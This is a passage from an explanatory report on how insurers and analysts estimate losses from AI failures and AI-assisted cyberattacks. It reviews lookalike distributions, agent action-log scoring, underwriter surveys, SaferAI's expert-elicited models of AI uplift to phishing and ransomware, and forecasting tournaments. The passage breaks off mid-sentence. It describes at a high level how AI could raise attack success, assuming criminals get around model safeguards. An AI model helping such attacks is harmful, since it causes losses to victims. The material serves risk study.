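A VaR requires a distribution of losses, and there are too few AI losses to fit one. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process with a longer record and adjusting it for AI. Perrier demonstrates this with an invented logistics business that has three stages. Each stage has an ordinary distribution without AI, a better one with AI, and a small added chance that the AI fails in an unusual way.

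| Stage | Without AI | With AI, normally | With AI, rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand (error, %) | Normal, standard deviation 15 | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.7 |
| Picking goods (time) | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto |
| Delivery (time) | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

Perrier sets the chance of a rare failure at about 2% for forecasting and picking. Because a bad forecast can slow down picking, Perrier links the stages in two ways, with a copula and with a Markov chain. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions so that bad results at different stages tend to occur together. A Markov chain moves the process between states, such as working, minor failure and major failure, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Perrier then simulates the process many times with no AI, with AI only in picking,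 and with AI at every stage.

| | Copula: 1-in-20 VaR | Copula: TVaR | Markov chain: 1-in-20 VaR | Markov chain: TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| AI in picking only | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| AI at every stage | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

The two versions use different scales, so changes can be compared only within a column. Using AI at every stage cuts the VaR by 29% in the copula version and raises it by 82% in the Markov version. Perrier's conclusion that AI typically lowers the average outcome holds only for the copula version. The TVaR for full AI rises in both versions, which is consistent with AI causing rare but severe failures, but the simulation cannot confirm this because it assumed such failures from the start.

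A more basic problem with the copula results is that the total appears to add forecast errors in percent to times in other units, since the average without AI is 12.97 and the averages of the three stages add up to 13.1. A forecast that is 20% too low would then cancel 20 units of delay. Forecast errors account for about 90% of the variation before correlation is included, so most of the fall in VaR probably comes from assuming that AI forecasts are more accurate. The "extreme" forecast errors average only 3.7, while an ordinary AI error is about 8. An insurer would have to convert every stage into money before using the method.

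The assumption about the rare failure is the weakest, because the borrowed distribution contains no information about it. In picking, for example, AI normally reduces the average time from 10 units to 8. With a 2% chance of failure, AI loses this advantage if failures take more than 108 units on average. The break-even point is 208 units at a 1% chance and 58 at 4%. A warehouse's old records can show how long picking usually takes, but not which of these cases applies to a new AI system.

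Perrier suggests refitting the distributions as real data arrive. The hypothetical business runs the process once a day, so a 2% failure would occur about seven times a year. Seven cases would be enough for a rough estimate of the frequency but would help little in estimating the largest possible failure. Until more data arrive, the method is better for estimating ordinary losses than the extreme ones that determine how much capital an insurer needs.

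### Pricing an agent from the record of its actions

Xu and colleagues base their estimate on what an agent does rather than on a similar process. Their method needs a log of the agent's actions on one task, a profile of the customer, and the terms of the policy. The profile matters because the same action can cost some customers far more than others. They assume that customers have an average of $2,000 in assets at risk if their agent only reads files and $250,000 if it handles financial operations.

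A program first sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then gives each action a risk score:

**Action score = α × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution)**

Here α measures how hard the action is to reverse, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. Reach is how much the action affects, and attribution is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero.

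In their worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions are harmless reads, tests or checks. Editing the program scores 0.08, and updating the database without a trial run scores 0.62. The session's score is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of a tail score, which gives 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.29. A standard S-shaped formula converts this into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

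Xu and colleagues define the tail score as the average of the worst fifth of actions, here two of the ten, but the example uses only the worst one. Averaging the worst two gives 0.35 instead of 0.62, which lowers the chance of failure to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The session would then stay below the 15% level at which their proposed safety rule stops the agent, so the database update would go ahead.

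For a whole portfolio, the amount at stake comes from a set of severity scenarios. In the table below, Xu and colleagues chose the figures in the first two columns, and the last column is the product of the first two.

| Type of task | Chance of a claim per task | Average loss per claim | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,916 |
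| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $287 |

With equal numbers of each task type, the average expected loss is about $19,900 per task. An insurer that charged this amount for every task would overcharge the three types with lower expected losses by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharge financial tasks by $55,000. Xu and colleagues report almost exactly these figures as the unfair subsidy that their method removes. The subsidy therefore results from the severity table, where financial tasks account for 94% of the expected loss, and would exist regardless of what the agents' logs contained.

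That makes the financial severity the weakest assumption. Xu and colleagues use a lognormal distribution with a median of about $163,000 and a spread parameter of 1.5. Raising the parameter to 2 leaves the median unchanged but increases the average loss from $501,000 to $1.2 million. They check the scale of their severities against 31 public cases, including Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million through faulty automated orders in 2012. Although such cases show that very large losses can happen, they cannot be used to determine whether the spread parameter should be 1.5 or 2.

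The evidence for the action scores is also modest. In a test on 5,000 real coding sessions, they ranked a failed session above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% for the session score alone. Converting a score into a probability with an S-shaped formula does not change the ranking, so it is unclear where the improvement over the session score came from. An expert accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, but rated the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest.

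The method looks more useful for deciding which actions a person should check. On 1,000 real coding sessions, a rule based on the scores sent 19% for review and left a TVaR of $3,069 for the worst 5% of sessions. A simpler rule that flagged dangerous tools sent 26% for review and left a TVaR of $5,018. The dollar amounts again depend on the assumed severities, but scaling them all by the same factor would not change which rule did better. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence for comparing policies, not as final insurance rates.

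### Asking underwriters how bad it could be

An analyst who lacks loss data can also ask insurers. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, sent its members a survey in April 2025 and had collected 144 responses by the third quarter, 94% of them from underwriters. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* describes the resulting report as the association's first on the subject.

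Members could choose from 65 scenarios, but only four received enough responses to analyse. The association scored each from 1 to 5 for viability, based on how far customers already use AI in the way described, and for magnitude, based on the loss as a share of the policy limit. It multiplied the two to get the overall score. Respondent numbers below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Scenario | Respondents | Viability | Magnitude | Overall (out of 25) |
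|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 19 | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction takes a firm's systems offline | 8 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures its passenger | 11 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A product designed or made by AI needs a recall | 6 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The association labels the top two scenarios "moderate" and describes underwriters as only modestly concerned overall. So few people rated these scenarios that one different answer could reverse their order. If one of the eight people who rated the system outage had expected a full-limit loss instead of one below 15% of the limit, that scenario would have scored 11.1 and ranked first. The report gives the bad-advice scenario a viability of 2.73 in one place and 2.82 in another, but the scenario ranks first with either figure.

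Respondents disagreed widely about severity, which the averages don't show. For the self-driving car, 36% expected a loss of no more than 15% of the policy limit, and another 36% thought it could reach the full limit. The 1-to-5 magnitude score compresses this difference. A full-limit loss is at least 40 times as large as one below 2.5% of the limit, but its score is only five times as high. An analyst would do better to use the underlying answers than the score.

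Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information on how customers use AI. In the bad-advice scenario, a third did not know whether firms tested their systems adequately, yet 89% considered the firms' risk management adequate. Respondents also had to assume that the policy covered the loss and to consider one policy at a time, so the survey gives some indication of the size of individual claims but does not account for exclusions or accumulation risk.

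### The $3.5 trillion cyberattack

The largest published figures measure losses to the whole economy. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They estimated the global loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States.

The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities. Lloyd's published losses for the mildest and most extreme versions, and the average implies a loss of about $9 trillion for the middle version.

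| Version | Chance | Loss over five years | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (implied) | About $46 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion on average | $138 billion |

The $3.5 trillion average assumes that one of the attacks has happened. Multiplying it by the 3.94% probability of an attack gives an expected loss of about $138 billion, which Lloyd's rounds to $140 billion. Treating $3.5 trillion as the expected loss would overstate it by a factor of about 25.

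Lloyd's is less clear about what period the 3.94% covers. It describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years but also labels them 1 in 30 years, 1 in 200 years and 1 in 1,000 years, which match yearly chances. Its glossary repeats the five-year definition, then gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. If 3.94% is a five-year chance, the yearly chance is about 0.8% and the expected loss is about $28 billion a year. If it is a yearly chance, the expected loss is $138 billion a year and the chance of an attack within five years is about 18%. Anyone using the scenario to set a price would first need to know which period applies.

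The modellers forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, with and without the attack. The loss is the gap between the two forecasts, added up over five years. Suppose the world would normally produce $100 trillion a year, and an attack cuts output by 1.5% in the first year, 1% in the second, 0.5% in the third and 0.25% in each of the last two. The total loss is 3.5% of one year's output, or $3.5 trillion, even though output never falls by more than 1.5% in any year.

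This method includes losses at firms that were not attacked, such as a factory whose customers cannot pay. It misses losses that transfer money without reducing production. In the invoice scenario, a firm that pays the wrong supplier loses $200,000 and somebody else gains it, so GDP might hardly change. Spending on repairs can raise GDP. A GDP estimate is therefore a poor starting point for AI losses that consist mainly of fraud, misdirected payments or court-awarded damages.

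The $3.5 trillion estimate is also a poor guide to insured losses. Lloyd's estimated worldwide cyber insurance premiums at just over $9 billion in the year before the scenario, so the loss is nearly 400 times that amount. Most of it would fall on firms and households without a policy that covered it.

Lloyd's does not appear to have published an AI scenario in this series since, and its overview, *Building global resilience against systemic risk*, mentions none. Scenarios added later include a human pandemic, with a loss of $13.6 trillion, and a solar storm, which Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss* describes.

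### How much definitions explain

Other estimates of the loss from a catastrophic cyberattack are far smaller than Lloyd's. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collected seven of them and argued that they might differ by no more than a factor of ten once readers account for differences in what they measure.

| Year | What the estimate measures | Where | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
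| 2014 | Insured loss, probability not defined | World | £20 billion |
| 2015 | Economic loss over five years, chosen scenarios | US | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic loss, 1 in 100 years | World, financial sector | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured loss, chosen scenarios | US | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | Insured loss, chosen scenarios | UK | £29 billion |
| 2023 | Economic loss over five years, chosen scenarios | US | $1,100 billion |
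| 2023 | Insured loss, 1 in 250 years | US | $30 billion |

The four US estimates can be compared fairly cleanly. The largest is 46 times the smallest, and almost all of that spread is between insured and economic losses. The two insured losses differ by only 26%, and the two economic losses by 7%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both economic estimates came from work by Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre, so similar methods may explain why they are close. The 2015 estimate is also for a power blackout, while the 2023 estimate is for the payments attack. The insured estimates are not based on the same probability, since one is a 1-in-250-year loss and the other comes from chosen scenarios.

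The UK figure doesn't fit Trout's explanation, because an insured loss of £29 billion is larger than either estimate for the US, which has a much bigger economy. The figure comes from an official report on the UK's public finances, so it may not measure insured losses. If it does, the gap must come from differences in the scenarios or models.

According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), a report by AIUC, which sells AI cover, puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. The wider damage could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses became less willing to adopt AI and investors pulled out. Neither figure estimates insured losses. To estimate its own, an insurer would have to start from its policies and count how many customers the event would affect.

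## Estimating how likely the event is

An analyst can usually defend an estimate of the size of a loss better than an estimate of its probability, because much of a loss can be counted. In the invoice scenario, the insurer can ask its customers whether an employee approves payments, and it can look up how much money firms usually recover after paying the wrong account. Policy limits cap what it could owe. The frequency of one event in a hundred years has much weaker support, because it is the product of four assumed figures about faulty updates and failed checks, and a customer survey could improve only one of them.

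An insurer can learn much more about severity than about frequency from a single event. If a faulty update cost customers $50 million tomorrow, the insurer would know roughly what such an event costs, but not whether to expect the next one in five years or in five hundred. The frequency of attacks is even harder to estimate because it depends on the decisions of attackers, who change their plans when defences improve.

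The detail that helps an analyst estimate a loss also makes the scenario less likely. For any two events A and B,

**P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)**

and the last term is never more than 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault at a model provider costs its customers money next year. If one in three such faults comes from an update, and one in four of those updates misreads account numbers, the chance of the detailed version is 10% × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 0.8%.

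A detailed scenario is more convincing than a general one because it explains how the loss comes about. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension of relations would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first group's question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland.

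Splitting a scenario into many steps can make the estimate too low. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance give a combined chance of only 11%, and the analyst may have left out other routes to the same loss. The analyst therefore needs to split the scenario far enough to estimate each step, but not so far that the result covers only one of many routes to the loss.

### Splitting an attack into parts

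Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack four times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is

**50 groups × 4 attempts × 2% × $5 million = $20 million a year**

If AI raises the number of attempts to six and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises by $25 million to $45 million. These figures are illustrative.

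| Case | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 × 4 × 2% = 4 | $20 million |
| More attempts only | 50 × 6 × 2% = 6 | $30 million |
| Higher success rate only | 50 × 4 × 3% = 6 | $30 million |
| Both | 50 × 6 × 3% = 9 | $45 million |

Each change adds $10 million by itself. The remaining $5 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. An insurer would base its price on the $45 million, since it pays for attacks whether or not AI helped. The $25 million matters more to an AI developer or a regulator who wants to know how much harm a model adds.

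The analyst can split the success rate further into the steps of an attack. An attacker might have a 20% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of then reaching the important machines, a 40% chance of avoiding detection and a 50% chance of encrypting the data. Multiplying these gives a success rate of 2%. Changing only the first figure to 30% raises the success rate to 3%.

Multiplying the factors gives a misleading estimate when a change in one affects another. If higher profits attract 25 more groups, the expected loss is $67.5 million rather than $45 million. If defenders then spend enough to push the success rate back to 2%, the expected loss returns to $45 million. An analyst who estimated each factor separately would miss both reactions.

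### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, using the same four factors as the example above.

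The team started with types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations in the methodology paper's example. It dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates and favoured attacks that were already common. The nine remaining scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. They include data theft with bought passwords, the theft and resale of network access, and attacks that overload a website. To see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets, the team included one pair of scenarios on ransomware against small and large firms and another on sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

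For each scenario, the team first estimated the four factors without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the figures. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team gave one of them 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified. He objected to all three, although deliberately false figures may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

The team then connected the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that point to it. The network starts with AI test scores, which affect the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of completing each step and the damage per success. These combine into the expected loss.

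The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups, such as gaining access and moving between machines. A model includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack, and experts estimate its probability on the assumption that the attacker has completed the step before. The model multiplies steps that are all necessary. If an attacker can try two independent routes, the chance that at least one works is

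**P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)**

For example, a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw give a combined chance of 44%.

### From a test score to a probability

Murray and colleagues examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models, and chose two. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the Cybench tasks by difficulty, using the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. For BountyBench, a language model ranked the tasks by difficulty, and an expert partly checked the ranking.

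Experts then estimated how likely a criminal group using an AI model is to complete this step, given the hardest task the model can reliably solve. Their estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve from test score to probability. However, a model's ability to solve puzzles is only indirect evidence of what criminals could do with it. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

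For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The team turned these answers into probability distributions. For quantities such as the number of attempts, it used a distribution with a mean of

**(lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6**

If six attempts a year is the most likely number but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 40, the mean is (2 + 4 × 6 + 40)/6 = 11, almost twice the best guess. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore understate the expected loss.

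To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the expected loss, then repeats the process many times. The results show how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss. They leave out the variation between good and bad years, so they do not form an exceedance curve. If 1 in 200 simulated results exceeds $1 billion, then in the experts' view there is a 1-in-200 chance that the average yearly loss is more than $1 billion. An insurer that read this figure as its 1-in-200 VaR would probably hold too little capital. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

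### Human experts and simulated ones

The ransomware model for small firms has ten factors, so each expert could face 50 questions in each of two rounds. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Between rounds, the experts discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The process took so much time that human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios.

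For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five invented professional backgrounds and averaging its answers. One human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the model multiplies factors together. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. In the full model, human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

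That gap makes the results for the other eight scenarios hard to rely on. The human estimates are not a firm standard either. One expert ignored the starting figure and gave a value a third of the level without AI. The team also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some made little allowance for being wrong when they disagreed with the group.

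Discussion can also lead experts to agree just because they settled on the same argument. In an earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) split experts into two groups and asked how much AI would help criminals develop and use malware. Both groups started from a 25% chance of success without AI, but their estimates diverged after each settled on a different argument from its discussion. An analyst who had heard only one group would have wrongly treated its agreement as evidence that its estimate was right.

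### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss compared with no AI. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails. Estimated losses were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly raised the number of attacks, and in others the success rate or the damage.

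The expected loss fell in only two cases, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because the experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI.

This can happen because the mean depends on the range as well as the most likely number. Suppose that without AI the most likely number of attempts is 6, with a range from 2 to 40 and a mean of 11. If a simulated expert raises the most likely number to 7 but gives a range from 4 to 10, the mean drops to 7. The model then shows a fall in risk even though the expert thinks attackers will probably try more often.

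Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for comparing risks and deciding which defences to improve first. Even comparisons need care, because the shape of an answer can turn an increase into a decrease. The models assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not respond to AI with better defences. Both assumptions push the estimates up, while the simulated experts' low figures push them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

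### Whether to estimate the parts or the whole

In 2026, a commenter on SaferAI's summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, raised a basic objection. He suspected that experts would do better if someone described the AI model to them and asked them to estimate the yearly damage directly. They could then account for things the risk model omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals, or defenders using AI to find flaws in their own software.

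SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each picture a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cited a textbook that draws on studies from 1988 to 1996 in which estimating the parts separately gave better results, but conceded that errors in combining the parts might cancel this advantage. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and that a model chosen by the organisers obscures that disagreement.

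His point is strong for an insurer, which needs the total, but a single figure for yearly damage would not help a security team decide which step to defend. SaferAI would like to collect and compare both kinds of estimate but has not had the time or money. A large gap between the two would at least show that either the model had left out something the experts thought important or the experts had not thought through the steps.

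Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe similar difficulties in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts. (Several of the paper's authors work for SaferAI.) They write that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Correcting for this takes many extra estimates, since five factors have 10 pairs that could be related and ten factors have 45.

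Treating the success rates of an attack's steps as unrelated can greatly understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has four steps, and for each step an expert thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the four rates are unrelated, the average chance of completing all four steps is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If one underlying AI skill makes all four rates high or all four low, the average is 3.1%, almost four times as much. SaferAI's models capture some of this effect because several steps depend on the same benchmark score.

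Jackson and colleagues also note that models like these cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their combined total may be a lower bound. A lower bound is acceptable for ranking defences, but an insurer setting capital needs an upper estimate. Adding detail won't necessarily help, since the extra figures may be guesses that only make the result look more accurate.

The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that two leading models in 2026 scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in their ability to exploit software flaws. A risk model that relies on such a test cannot reflect further progress. SaferAI says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its risk modelling, and it is working on adding other evidence, including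 more realistic hacking exercises and incident records.

### Cooke's classical model

SaferAI gave every expert equal weight because it had no record of who estimated well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure this around 1990. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Experts who do better on the test questions get more weight in the final estimate.

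For each test question, an expert typically gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the ranges will contain on average 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst calculates

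**2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)**

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each range and pᵢ is the share that should have. The analyst then looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could be perfectly calibrated and still say almost nothing useful. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. As *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains, an expert whose performance falls below a chosen threshold gets no weight at all.

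In the example below, three experts estimate the yearly chance of a major failure at a model provider. The test results, informativeness scores and estimates are invented, and the calibration threshold is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 53% | 1% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0% | 0.1% |
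| C | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 47% | 4% |

Expert B gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only 2 were expected to. The weighted estimate is 2.4% a year, compared with 1.7% if all three experts are weighted equally. For a $500 million loss, the difference adds $3.5 million a year to the expected loss.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as its test. For a model provider, an analyst could ask how long past outages lasted or how many updates the provider withdrew last year. But an expert who knows ordinary outages well may have no special skill at judging a failure that has never happened. The questions may also overlap. If one bad month at one provider determines the answers to five questions, the experts have effectively answered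 fewer than 20. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

Some evidence suggests that Cooke's weights improve on a simple average, but it is weaker than it first appears. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. However, the comparison used Cooke's own formula to score the results on the same questions used to set the weights, which gave his method an advantage. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as other methods or only slightly worse.

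Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which the analyst sets the weights with some of the test questions and scores the combined estimate on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, and Cooke's method outperformed equal weights in 26. It did so because its ranges were about twice as informative, although equal weights were better calibrated. Poorer calibration is an important drawback for an insurer, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the losses it needs capital for. An insurer could reasonably use the test questions to exclude very overconfident experts and weight the others equally.

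Analysts could use the same test on simulated experts, whose reliability is otherwise hard to judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found the clearest benefit when some of the models were unreliable. This shows that the method can detect a bad model, but the questions had known answers, so it doesn't show that a good model can estimate the chance of an unprecedented loss.

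### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Estimates of the most extreme AI losses differ far more than the three experts' estimates in the example. From June to October 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in four stages, alone and in teams, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

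AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses machine-written summaries. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups' estimates barely moved closer after months of debate.

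A 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and a 0.38% chance is about 1 in 20,000. The yearly risk will probably change as AI develops. No insurer would pay claims after human extinction, but the tournament matters for valuing smaller losses because it shows that well-informed people with good incentives can discuss the same evidence for months and still give estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

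According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 shorter-term questions now have answers, on subjects including AI progress, renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

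Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki reports that experts had given an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, to a set of AI advances that later happened. We can't judge either group's calibration from these averages, because they leave out predicted advances that didn't happen. A forecaster who gave every possible advance a high probability would score well.

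### Does short-term accuracy say anything about long-term risk?

The best reason to judge long-term forecasts by short-term accuracy is that long-term forecasts depend on short-term ones. A forecaster who expected slow progress in AI by 2025 probably assumed slow progress when estimating the risk by 2100. If the first forecast was wrong, the second needs revising too. Good forecasters also have habits that should help over any period, such as looking for similar past cases and changing their minds when evidence arrives. On this view, the superforecasters' low estimates of AI progress are a reason to put less trust in their 0.38% estimate of the risk by 2100.

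Critics point out that the two groups were about equally accurate overall but still differed by a factor of eight on extinction. Short-term accuracy supports one long-term view over another only if the two views lead to different short-term predictions. Someone could predict every advance in AI and still be wrong about whether advanced AI would kill people, because that depends on how developers, governments and the systems themselves behave in conditions that don't exist yet. Forecasters learn from frequent feedback, and on this question they get none. Some conclude that such probabilities are unfit for policy.

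Even humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about which estimate is right, just as five years without a loss do little to distinguish between two low loss rates. Someone who now considers the 3% and 0.38% estimates equally credible should then favour the lower one by only 50.7 to 49.3.

The case against judging forecasters by their short-term accuracy is more convincing when the choice is between two estimates for 2100. Short-term accuracy matters much more for a one-year insurance policy. Within a year or two, an insurer can check who correctly predicted how often criminals attack, how many attempts succeed and how quickly AI models improve. It still could not check estimates of the chance of an unprecedented failure at a model provider this way.

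Short-term questions are more useful when the two sides disagree about them. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

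Suppose the concerned group gave some event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 10%. An observer who trusted both groups equally would start by putting the chance of the catastrophe at about 10%. If the event happened, the observer should trust the concerned group four times as much as the sceptics, which raises the estimate to 16%. If it didn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 8%. The observer would therefore learn more from one well-chosen question by 2030 than humanity's survival to 2100 would reveal about the tournament's two estimates.

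## Turning scenarios into a price or a capital requirement

Once an insurer has a loss and a probability for each scenario, it combines them into one exceedance curve. It uses the curve to decide how much capital it would need in a bad year, and charges customers for that capital as well as for the average loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that all depend on one AI supplier. The insurer's analysts have written three scenarios for a failure at the supplier and assume at most one happens in a year. The figures are illustrative, and each loss is what the insurer would pay after deductibles and limits.

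| Scenario | Insurer's loss | Chance in a year | Chance × loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | $100 million | 2% | $2 million | 2.6% |
| Long outage | $600 million | 0.5% | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Corrupted model | $2.4 billion | 0.1% | $2.4 million | 0.1% |

The last column is the exceedance curve. The analyst starts with the probability of the largest loss and adds the probability of each smaller loss in turn, so the chance of losing at least $600 million is 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%. The probabilities can be added because the events are assumed not to happen in the same year. If the events were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be 2.59% rather than 2.6%, so the assumption makes little difference unless one failure makes another more likely.

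The expected loss is $7.4 million a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's loss typically lies from that average, is

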